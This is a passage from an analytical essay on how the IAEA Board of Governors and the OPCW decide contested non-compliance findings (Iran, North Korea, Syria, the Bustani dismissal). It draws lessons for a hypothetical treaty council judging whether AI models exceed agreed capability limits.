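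It would also be a very demanding rule for a treaty. If the limit were a success rate of 1% instead of 50%, a developer would need about 300 runs without a success to rule out a breach at the usual 5% significance level, and those runs would cover only the harness the testers used. Since nobody can try every harness, a strict reading would forbid almost any advanced model, including many harmless ones.

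Drafters could set a low standard of proof for some decisions and a higher one for others. State B's inability to rule out a breach might be enough to require a joint test and access to the company's records. A finding of non-compliance would need stronger evidence, such as 86 successes in 150 runs with a setup that both sides had examined. International investigators already use standards between suspicion and near-certainty, such as the "reasonable grounds to believe" standard that the OPCW has applied in Syria.

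State A and State B would still have to agree on what happens to the model during the joint test. If State B's company has to stop offering it, State A can take a competitor's product off the market for months on a weak suspicion. If the company doesn't have to stop, it may publish the weights before the testers finish.

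## How the IAEA Board turns a technical report into a finding

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already rules on breaches when the evidence is inconclusive. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, votes on what they report. Since 1991 the Board has found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements, including Iran twice.

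### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a country without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and signs a safeguards agreement with the Agency. These agreements follow a model from 1972 known as INFCIRC/153. The country declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration by weighing, counting and taking samples. For each site they work out how much material is missing:

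unaccounted for = (opening stock + deliveries − removals) − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 102 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Some of that may be measurement error or material stuck in the pipes, but the operator has to explain the rest.

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and reports it to all member states and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does not remedy it within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for equipment back. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

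Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors determine whether a state is complying, but in practice the Board now does this. Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, describes in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015) how the secretariat decided in 2003 that it no longer had to use the word "non-compliance" in its reports. It can describe what the inspectors found and let the Board decide whether to call it non-compliance. Findlay approves of this because governments need to see the secretariat as neutral and technical. He also found that no case up to 2015 had followed the straightforward procedure in the Statute.

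The outgoing Board appoints 13 of the 35 members, choosing the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology in the world and in each region. The General Conference, where every member state has a seat, elects the other 22. Each Board member has one vote, unless it is two years behind on its dues. A finding needs a majority of those voting for or against, so abstentions do not count. A quorum is two-thirds of the members, or 24. If 24 attended and 10 of them abstained, 8 votes would be enough to find a country in breach. The Statute does not stop a member from voting on its own case.

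### What counts as non-compliance

Neither the Statute nor INFCIRC/153 defines non-compliance. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, takes it to mean a material breach, one serious enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement. The most obvious example is diversion, the use of nuclear material for a weapon.

The officials who negotiated INFCIRC/153 knew that inspectors were unlikely to find a finished bomb, so paragraph 19 lets the Board report a state to the Security Council if the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer more. Paragraph 18 also lets the Board demand particular steps that it considers "essential and urgent".

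Paragraph 19 resembles the AI companies' "cannot rule out" rule, but the Board applies it to countries. John Carlson, former head of Australia's safeguards office, argues that the Board cannot infer diversion merely because it doesn't know what a state did with its material. He says the evidence should make diversion more likely than not, and the Agency should seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

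Carlson would require a state that has failed to declare something to satisfy the Agency that the failure had nothing to do with weapons. In his interpretation, refusing to cooperate is itself a material breach, so the Board does not have to decide whether diversion took place. He wants the Agency and its members to agree on a common interpretation.

### No arbitration over the Board's finding

Under paragraph 22 of INFCIRC/153, most disputes over a safeguards agreement can go to arbitration. The state and the Agency each choose an arbitrator, those two choose a third, and the decision binds both sides. The paragraph excludes disputes about a Board finding under paragraph 19, or about what the Board does as a result. A state can therefore ask arbitrators whether inspectors were entitled to enter a building, but not whether the Board was right that the Agency could not rule out diversion.

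The exception has a good reason, since a state could build a bomb before arbitrators reached a decision. But it also prevents arbitrators from reviewing the most serious accusation the Agency can make.

The exception may not cover every finding of non-compliance. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, it relied on Article XII.C and did not invoke paragraph 19, so a lawyer could have argued that the finding was open to arbitration. In 2025 the Board made findings under both provisions in the same resolution, which leaves less room for that argument. Under a separate provision of the Statute, disputes over the Statute's meaning go to the International Court of Justice.

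### Four earlier cases

The table compares the 2025 finding with three earlier ones and with the South Korean case, in which the Board made no finding. Votes are listed in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Case | Evidence | Vote | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | Plutonium samples that contradicted its declaration | 28–2–4 | Security Council urged it to comply, without sanctions |
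| South Korea, November 2004 | Undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments | None | No finding and no report to the Council |
| Iran, September 2005 | Secret nuclear work over 18 years | 22–1–12 | Report to the Council in February 2006, sanctions from December |
| Syria, June 2011 | Uranium traces and other signs of a bombed reactor | 17–6–11 | Report to the Council, which did not act |
| Iran, June 2025 | Uranium traces at undeclared sites, without a credible explanation | 19–3–11 | Report to the Council in September 2026 |

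The physical evidence was strongest against North Korea. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant with cloths and sent the particles to laboratories. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium-241, and half of it has changed after about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is

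2^(t/14.3) − 1

Laboratories found plutonium of several different ages, which meant that North Korea had separated it at least three times between 1989 and 1991. The IAEA's Director General asked to inspect two sites that seemed to contain waste from the separation. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, and the Board voted on its finding a few weeks later.

In 2004 South Korea disclosed to the Agency that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 and separated plutonium in the early 1980s. They had produced only about 0.2 grams of uranium, enriched to as much as 77%, and about 0.7 grams of plutonium. The Director General called the failure to declare this work a matter of serious concern. The Board's chair said the same in summing up the discussion, but noted the small quantities and South Korea's cooperation.

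The Board took nearly two years to find Iran in non-compliance. In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had hidden enrichment and other work for 18 years. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran at the time, and the Board deplored Iran's breaches but did not call them non-compliance. It made that finding in September 2005, after Iran had resumed converting uranium, and still cited the 2003 report as evidence of the breaches.

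Syria's case began when Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007. Syria cleared the ruins and let inspectors visit once. They found uranium particles, and Syria then refused further access. In 2011 the Director General concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. The Board voted 17 to 6 for a finding, with the 17 votes making up less than half of its 35 members. If the Statute required a majority of all members, the finding would have failed by one vote.

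The votes are a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Russia and China abstained on the 2005 finding on Iran and voted against the 2025 one, when their relations with Western governments were much worse.

### What the inspectors reported about Iran

In November 2024 the IAEA Board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a comprehensive assessment of the unresolved questions about Iran. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)*.

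Inspectors had found particles of processed uranium at sites that Iran had never declared as nuclear. Grossi concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three of them, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. All three had belonged to a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had kept leftover material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, then moved it, and the Agency did not know where. Some uranium from metal-making experiments in the 1990s was also unaccounted for. The Agency could not tell whether the missing material had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards.

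Iran had cleaned up the sites and given explanations that the inspectors did not find technically credible. Iran said in a written reply, which the IAEA circulated, that its security services had found further clues that sabotage or a malicious act had caused the contamination. It also pointed out that the NPT does not forbid enriching uranium to 60%, which Iran was doing under the Agency's monitoring.

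In *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the American non-profit Arms Control Association found clear evidence in Grossi's report that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations, but no evidence of a current secret weapons programme.

### What the Board added

The Board adopted its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, on 12 June 2025. The Board found that Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites constituted non-compliance. It found, under paragraph 19, that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It also found that Grossi's inability to confirm that the programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions within the Security Council's competence.

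The secretariat supplied the facts, and the Board decided what they meant legally and whether they mattered for international security. The breach it found was a failure to cooperate, which inspectors could document from six years of letters, meetings and refusals to answer. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb or had diverted any uranium.

In *Agenda item 6(f)* (2025), Australia's ambassador, Ian Biggs, supported the resolution, calling Iran's conduct an "unequivocal case of prolonged, serious non-compliance" and arguing that inaction would undermine the Board's role. According to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), 19 countries voted in favour, China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained. The 19 votes were 86% of those cast for or against, but only 54% of the Board's membership.

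Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant and increased production of enriched uranium, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards*.

### The attack the next day

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, the United States joined later, and the attacks lasted until 24 June. Israel had been preparing the operation for months, so the Board's vote is very unlikely to have caused it. Iranian media still link the two, and in Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* they accuse the Agency of issuing unfounded warnings that the attackers used as a justification.

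According to Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started, but they never got there. The Agency withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium often enough to detect within a month that a bomb's worth has gone missing. By early September, it had been unable to check Iran's stock for more than two and a half months. It last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of the fissile form, uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further.

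On 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding information and access, and Iran told the Agency that the Cairo agreement was over.

### Fifteen months to reach the Security Council

Article XII.C states that the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, written about earlier breaches, argues that this wording leaves the Board no choice. But the Statute sets no deadline, and in June 2025 the Board postponed deciding the timing and content of its report.

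France, Germany, Britain and the United States introduced the resolution that finally sent the report. Their statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), calls reporting a "mandatory obligation" and lists the Board's repeated decisions to defer it. The four had wanted to give Iran time to change course. In the summer of 2026 the Agency still had no access to any of Iran's nuclear facilities.

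| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demand for information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Finding recalled, report still deferred | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Support grew slowly, although the Board's membership also changed. By November 2025, Niger had replaced Burkina Faso as the third opponent. One country could not vote in September 2026 because it had not paid its dues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, objected to calling the result an international consensus when about a third of the Board had opposed it or withheld support.

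Baghaei also denied, in bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), that Iran had been in non-compliance, and argued that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks. The attacks cannot explain the June 2025 finding, which came before them and concerned much older uranium traces. His argument is stronger against the complaint that the Board added in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that Iran had not let inspectors check its enriched uranium for a year. Iran's ambassador said that war made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The four sponsors replied, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that according to the Agency no technical or nuclear safety reason currently prevented access, but this does not address Iran's fear of further airstrikes.

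The report did not itself impose sanctions. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely this time because Russia and China can veto it. Both had joined Iran in stating that the referral "lacks a legal basis". Western governments also maintain that the old UN sanctions have been back in force since September 2025 under a separate procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal, though Iran disputes this. Even a Council willing to act would therefore have had less to add than in 2006.

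Iran said after the vote that it would accept inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection* reports that in November Iran's mission in Vienna called the Board's findings "ultra vires" (beyond its legal powers). Paragraph 22 would make it hard for Iran to put that argument to arbitrators. Iran, Russia and China told the Board that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and the threat of new ones ended.

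JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" to let inspectors return. By then the Agency knew much less about Iran's uranium than it had on the day of the finding, mainly because of the war. The Board's resolutions had not restored any access.

### Whether the Board treats like cases alike

Pierre Goldschmidt ran the Agency's safeguards department until 2005 and was there during the South Korean case. He has argued that political considerations influenced the Board's decision not to report South Korea, or Egypt, which had also failed to declare nuclear material and experiments. In *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*, he discusses generic resolutions that the Security Council would pass in advance and apply to any state that broke its safeguards undertakings. He considers it essential to such a system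 that everyone knows what non-compliance is.

The usual reply is that the Board needs discretion to weigh how serious a breach was and how well the state cooperated. This explains fairly well why it treated South Korea and Iran differently. South Korea's scientists had made less than a gram of material, and its government disclosed the work. Iran had built large facilities in secret and changed its story when inspectors contradicted it. Carlson attributes the failures in South Korea and Egypt to problems like poor training and weak regulators, and says the Board can reasonably decline to make a finding if it is satisfied that no material was diverted.

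In 1992, Romania's new government asked the Agency to examine work done under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, whose scientists had secretly separated about 0.1 grams of plutonium, a seventh of the South Korean amount. The Board reported the case to the Security Council even though the government was cooperating fully. The seriousness of the violation and the state's cooperation therefore do not explain the decision. Romania's new leaders had an interest in exposing the old regime, while South Korea's government wanted to avoid a finding.

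Libya also cooperated after it gave up a secret weapons programme in 2003. The Board found Libya in non-compliance, praised its openness and reported it to the Security Council for information only. The Board could have done the same with South Korea. It would then have made clear to other governments that undeclared enrichment is a breach even in tiny quantities, without asking anyone to punish Seoul.

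The Iranian case of 2003–05 shows both a benefit and a drawback of the Board's discretion. By holding back the word "non-compliance", the Board gave the three European governments time to negotiate, and Iran suspended much of its enrichment work while they did. But the Board had known since 2003 about the breaches it condemned in 2005, so Iran could fairly attribute the finding to a change in the negotiations.

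Findlay doubts that a definition would help. He expects any wording to be hard to apply in marginal cases, where the evidence is suspicious but not damning, and wants the Board to stay flexible. He also complains that the Agency has hidden some countries' troubling records in general assessments. He wants it to publish its annual report on how states carry out their safeguards agreements, which would let outsiders compare the cases themselves.

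Goldschmidt's charge therefore seems right about South Korea, though not about every difference between the cases. The Board could explain how it used its discretion without giving it up. Its 2025 resolution gives 16 paragraphs of reasons for acting against Iran, while on South Korea governments got only the chair's summary of a discussion.

### What an AI council could borrow

Like the Board, a council ruling on AI models could be the only body that declares a breach, with its secretariat reporting only the success rate and the harness. The council could also copy the Board in treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach. If State B withholds its logs, or the best setup its company has found, the council could rule against it without settling what the model can do. As in Iran's case, the evidence would be a record of requests and the state's answers.

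Inspectors caught North Korea because their samples did not match its declaration, and they did not need to know how much plutonium it had. An AI treaty could also require State B's company to declare every test it had run, with the harness and the score. If inspectors then found logs of an undeclared run with a 60% success rate, State B would have made a false declaration, whatever a fair test of the model might show.

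A declared success rate can go out of date when somebody writes a better harness, whereas a stored quantity of uranium does not grow. The Agency can also search for what a state failed to declare, because uranium leaves traces. Its inspectors found particles in Iran more than fifteen years after the secret programme ended. If State B's company deleted a model, nothing comparable would remain unless somebody had kept logs or a copy.

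Paragraph 19 would be dangerous to copy word for word. For most countries, inspectors can account for the declared material and confirm that it has stayed in peaceful use, so only a few states risk a finding that the Agency cannot verify this. With AI, nobody can try every harness, so the clause would apply to State A's models as much as to State B's, and the council could accuse whichever state a majority disliked. A narrower version might work, letting the council act only if State B had prevented the secretariat from completing an agreed set of tests.

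The IAEA's pace would also be a problem for AI evaluations. The Board's 2025 finding concerned failures going back to 2019, and its finding on Syria came nearly four years after the building at issue was destroyed. In that time, an AI company may replace its leading model several times or publish the weights.

The countries with the most advanced AI would probably insist on permanent seats, which the leading nuclear states have in practice on the IAEA Board. State A could then propose the resolution against State B and vote for it, and State B could vote against it. Iran complains that the IAEA Board, which judges it, includes a country that bombed it. Barring both parties from voting would meet that objection, but the United States and China might refuse to join a council on those terms.

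State B would also have to tell inspectors where its largest data centres are and what runs in them. In 2025, Israel and the United States bombed sites in Iran, including plants that Iran had declared to the Agency. A government that expects an attack may accept a finding of non-cooperation rather than give inspectors that information.

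## How the OPCW decides contested findings

In 2025, 19 of the IAEA Board's 35 members voted to find Iran in breach, a share that would not have been enough in the OPCW's Executive Council. OPCW members have also argued for years about how much their inspectors may report. During the war in Syria, they at first let inspectors report that somebody had used chemical weapons, but not who. An AI secretariat would face the same problem if it studied the logs of a cyberattack by an AI agent, because it could describe what the agent did without naming the government or company that ran it.

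### The voting rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states. Under Article VIII, all of them sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets every year and elects the 41 members of the Executive Council to two-year terms. A Director-General leads the technical secretariat, which reports to both bodies. Each region has a fixed number of Council seats, some of which ordinarily go to the countries with the largest chemical industries. No country has a permanent seat, and Russia lost its place in 2023, when Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania won the Eastern European seats up for election.

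On matters of substance, the Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and 14 members can block a finding by not supporting it. The Conference must spend 24 hours seeking consensus before it votes, and then needs two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. If only a quorum of 97 members attended and 37 abstained, 40 votes could decide a matter for all 193.

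The OPCW's page *Executive Council* describes consensus as the Council's general practice. On Syria, however, states have resorted to majority voting in both the Council and the Conference since June 2018, according to The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* (2021).

### The inspection nobody has requested

Challenge inspections follow a third voting rule. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory, and the host's notice before inspectors arrive can be as little as 12 hours. The inspection goes ahead unless at least three-quarters of all Council members (31 of 41) vote to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, within 12 hours of receiving the request. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in that decision. If both have seats on the Council, 39 members remain, and the inspection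 goes ahead if any nine of them don't vote to stop it.

No government has requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's 29 years, even though governments have accused each other of keeping chemical weapons. A request is risky for the accuser, which has to supply the information behind its suspicion and may expose a spy or an intercepted message by doing so. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused will say the inspection cleared it. The Council may charge the accuser part of the cost if it decides the request was abusive. The accused can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser.

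A host can negotiate over the boundary of the site and delay access for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive. With 12 hours' notice, it has up to five days to hide evidence. Inspectors can watch the exits while they wait and stop a lorry loaded with shells. Watching the exits of a data centre would be much less useful, because inspectors outside would not notice somebody inside deleting a model.

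Members also have milder options, such as putting formal questions to another member under Article IX. In October 2021, 45 countries used this procedure to ask Russia about the nerve agent that had poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia had ten days to answer, and replied with questions of its own.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria over an attack in the town of Douma. OPCW investigators were already on their way there by agreement with the Syrian government, but they were not allowed to say who had used chemical weapons. Challenge inspectors would have had to cross the same war zone, but they might have had a broader mandate. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), an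 investigation of alleged use under Article IX can in certain cases determine whether a particular member state used chemical weapons.

### Who may name the attacker

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared a chemical weapons stockpile, which other countries helped to destroy. Attacks continued, mostly with chlorine, a common industrial chemical that states may own but not use as a weapon.

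In 2014 the OPCW's Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria. Jakob's *Allegations of chemical weapons use in Syria* reports that the mission had examined 80 allegations by early 2022 and confirmed use or likely use in 20 cases. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible, which made it easier for Syria to let the investigators in but left confirmed attacks without an official culprit.

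In August 2015, the UN Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to try to identify the perpetrators of attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed. It blamed the Syrian government for four attacks, including the April 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Islamic State for two. Russia, Syria's ally, had voted to create the mechanism but vetoed the renewal of its mandate in November 2017.

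Russia has no veto at the OPCW. In June 2018, at a special session of the Conference, members voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify perpetrators itself. The secretariat formed an Investigation and Identification Team to investigate the attacks in Syria that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed but the joint mechanism had not reported on.

The team names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that it has identified the right one. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use this standard, which is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal court. Nobody has attached a percentage to it. An unquantified standard is probably unavoidable when investigators have to combine chemical analysis, witness statements and flight sightings, but it would be a poor choice for a disputed success rate, where the risk of error can be calculated.

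In its first report, in April 2020, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. Syria had not let the investigators visit, but they linked the sarin to the government because it had the same chemical signature as samples the OPCW had kept from Syria's declared stockpile (Masterson 2020, *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*). An AI secretariat could prepare for a similar comparison by keeping a copy of every declared model, or at least a record of its outputs on a fixed set of prompts.

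### Whether the Convention allows attribution

China said that creating such a team was beyond the Convention's mandate, and Russia called it a violation of both the Convention and the UN Charter. They had a reasonable argument. Article IX of the Convention provides a procedure for accusations between states, with deadlines and safeguards for the accused, and the Convention nowhere mentions a standing team that names perpetrators. Members would ordinarily add a new power by amending the Convention, and a single vote against that kind of amendment defeats it. The team's supporters instead created it by a two-thirds vote, which Russia could not block alone.

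The team's supporters say no amendment was necessary. Under Article VIII, the Conference can decide any question within the Convention's scope and reviews members' compliance, and the secretariat must carry out functions the Conference delegates to it. The Convention's rules on investigating alleged use also require inspectors to report any information that might help identify where a weapon came from, such as impurities in a sample, so a team that had matched the impurities to Syria's stockpile could hardly withhold the result.

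The supporters seem to have the better reading of the text, although no court has ruled on it. They also did not let the investigators decide guilt. The investigators say in their reports that they have no authority to make final findings of non-compliance, which remains the job of the Council and the Conference.

Even so, the quarrel over the mandate gave Syria a way to dismiss reports without discussing their contents. An AI treaty could prevent much of this by stating whether the secretariat may name the state behind a model or an attack. If negotiators left this out because they could not agree, State B would raise the same objection after the first unwelcome report.

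Russia also disputed the evidence. The United Nations' *Syria Must Declare All Chemical Warfare Agents Produced at Former Production Facility* records a 2021 Security Council debate about the team's second report, which blamed a Syrian helicopter for a chlorine attack on the town of Saraqib. Russia's representative said that the team had never visited the site, that half its witnesses belonged to the White Helmets, a rescue organisation in opposition-held areas, and that the same organisation had collected the evidence. India, which was not a close ally of Syria, also thought the report did not meet the requirements of an impartial investigation.

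These are real weaknesses. The yellow rain accusation ran into trouble in large part because it relied on leaves that refugees had carried across borders. But Syria had caused some of the weaknesses in its own case by refusing access. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) adds that Syria's own theory, a staged attack by terrorists, appeared to depend on material that Syria would not show the team. If investigators could never draw conclusions without visiting the site, any government could avoid a finding by refusing visas.

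### From a finding to a penalty

On 9 July 2020 the Council adopted a decision on the Ltamenah report by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. China, Iran and Russia voted against it. The decision needed 28 votes, so it would have failed if two of its supporters had abstained.

The Council went further than the report, concluding that Syria's use of sarin in 2017 established "by direct implication" that it had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons, according to the summary in HSToday. Syria had claimed in 2013 to have declared everything. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons and resolve every outstanding question about its original declaration. Syria met none of these demands. The Council also ordered inspections twice a year at two airbases that the report had linked to the attacks.

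The matter then passed to the Conference, which voted on 21 April 2021, by 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold any office in the organisation. No member had lost these rights before. Syria kept its membership, because the Convention does not allow expulsion, and it still had to accept inspections.

Vietnam's representative pointed out in the Security Council that the countries not counted in the vote outnumbered those that voted for the suspension. Of the 91 that were not counted, 34 had abstained, 14 were absent or had lost their vote over unpaid dues, and 43 had not registered for the session.

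The Trench compared this vote with the one that created the attribution team in 2018. Support grew only from 82 votes to 87, but opposition fell from 24 to 15. Just two of the original opponents, Botswana and the Philippines, changed sides. Another eight, including India, South Africa and Vietnam, abstained instead. That shift would have made no difference in the Council, but in the Conference it helped raise the share in favour from 77% to 85%.

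### What the new Syrian government disclosed

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. The OPCW Director-General's report *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that Assad's government had declared 26 locations, while the secretariat had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 of these suspected sites. At several, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents.

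The Syrian mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs similar to those used at Ltamenah and 25 surface-to-surface munitions similar to those used in Ghouta, according to Fenix Insight. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, reports in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (2026) that the finds also included ingredients for sarin and the stabiliser hexamine. Investigators had treated hexamine as a sign of government-made sarin because Syria's weapons programme used it.

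These finds nearly settle the dispute over Syria's declaration. The secretariat had said since 2014 that it could not accept the declaration as accurate and complete, and the new government amended it on 15 June 2026 to add weapons and sites that Assad's government had left out. The Council's 2020 inference from the Ltamenah attacks was correct.

They support the attribution of the attacks less directly. Syria's government had denied keeping any chemical weapons, so finding bombs of the right type in its stores removes much of its defence. But the stored bombs do not show who dropped another one in March 2017. The new government also has an interest in exposing the old one, as Romania's did in 1992, although OPCW inspectors saw the munitions for themselves. The secretariat may learn more about particular attacks once it has analysed the documents. UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons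 found in Syria* (2026) reports that more than 60,000 pages have been handed over.

Russia's delegate still told the Security Council in June that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and was assigning blame too quickly. Meanwhile, some evidence has disappeared. Inspectors had been told of 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, but the cylinders later went missing, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect a completely accurate declaration. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Katoub partly blames Israeli airstrikes, which hit known chemical weapons stocks after Assad fell.

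The 2021 decision penalizing Syria said the country would regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had met all three of the Council's demands. In May 2026 he reported that it had met none. The Conference had already allowed an exception in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made" and declared that this set no precedent.

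The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, exactly six years after its original decision. TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria’s rights under Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that 67 countries sponsored the proposal and the Council adopted it by consensus. The decision rewarded "constructive engagement", a phrase quoted in Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* (2026) that 19 of the secretariat's 26 questions about Syria's declaration were still open ten days before the decision, and that Syria still has to answer them.

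This was probably a sensible outcome, since a government that gets nothing for disclosing its predecessor's weapons has less reason to look for more. But members had set a condition that even a cooperative government could not meet within a reasonable time. An AI council could easily do the same by suspending State B until it proved that no copy of a forbidden model remained on its territory, which State B could never prove. The council could instead require a list of steps that State B could complete, such as handing over logs and letting inspectors search named data centres.

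### The removal of José Bustani

The secretariat's reports are more credible if governments cannot punish the people who write them. Article VIII forbids staff to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. Nevertheless, the United States had the head of the OPCW removed in 2002.

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had been Director-General since 1997, and members had unanimously reappointed him to a second term due to end in 2005. The United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, accused him of mismanaging the organisation's money and staff. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors into the country while the United States was preparing the case for war.

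In March 2002 the United States proposed a motion of no confidence in the Director-General, José Bustani, in the Council. It received 17 of the 28 votes it needed, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then took the matter to a special session of the Conference, where abstentions do not count. On 22 April members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstaining. The 48 were about a third of the organisation's members, but 87% of those who voted for or against.

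Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international organisations. In July 2003 it ruled the dismissal unlawful. The tribunal reasoned that if members could end a director's fixed term whenever they liked, the office would be open to political pressure. It said dismissal might be justified for grave misconduct, but only after a fair procedure in which the director could answer the charges before an independent body, and Bustani had been given no such procedure. The tribunal awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and 50,000 euros in further damages.

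He had not asked for his job back, and a successor had held it for a year. The ruling made the dismissal expensive for the organisation, but the United States had still got the dismissal it wanted. The head of an AI secretariat would be in a similar position after reporting that an American or Chinese model had crossed a threshold. A treaty could give the head one long term without reappointment and let members dismiss them only after an independent tribunal had found misconduct, though governments could still cut the secretariat's budget.

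### The dissent over Douma

Pressure on the OPCW's findings can also come from inside the organisation. On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, then under siege by Syrian government forces. The Fact-Finding Mission reached the site two weeks later and found two yellow gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and the other on a bed under a hole in the ceiling of a top-floor room. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon.

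The mission did not say who was responsible, but in Douma it was hard to establish what had happened without implying who had done it. Only the government and its allies had aircraft, so cylinders dropped from the air must have come from their side. If somebody had carried the cylinders upstairs, the rebels had probably staged the attack.

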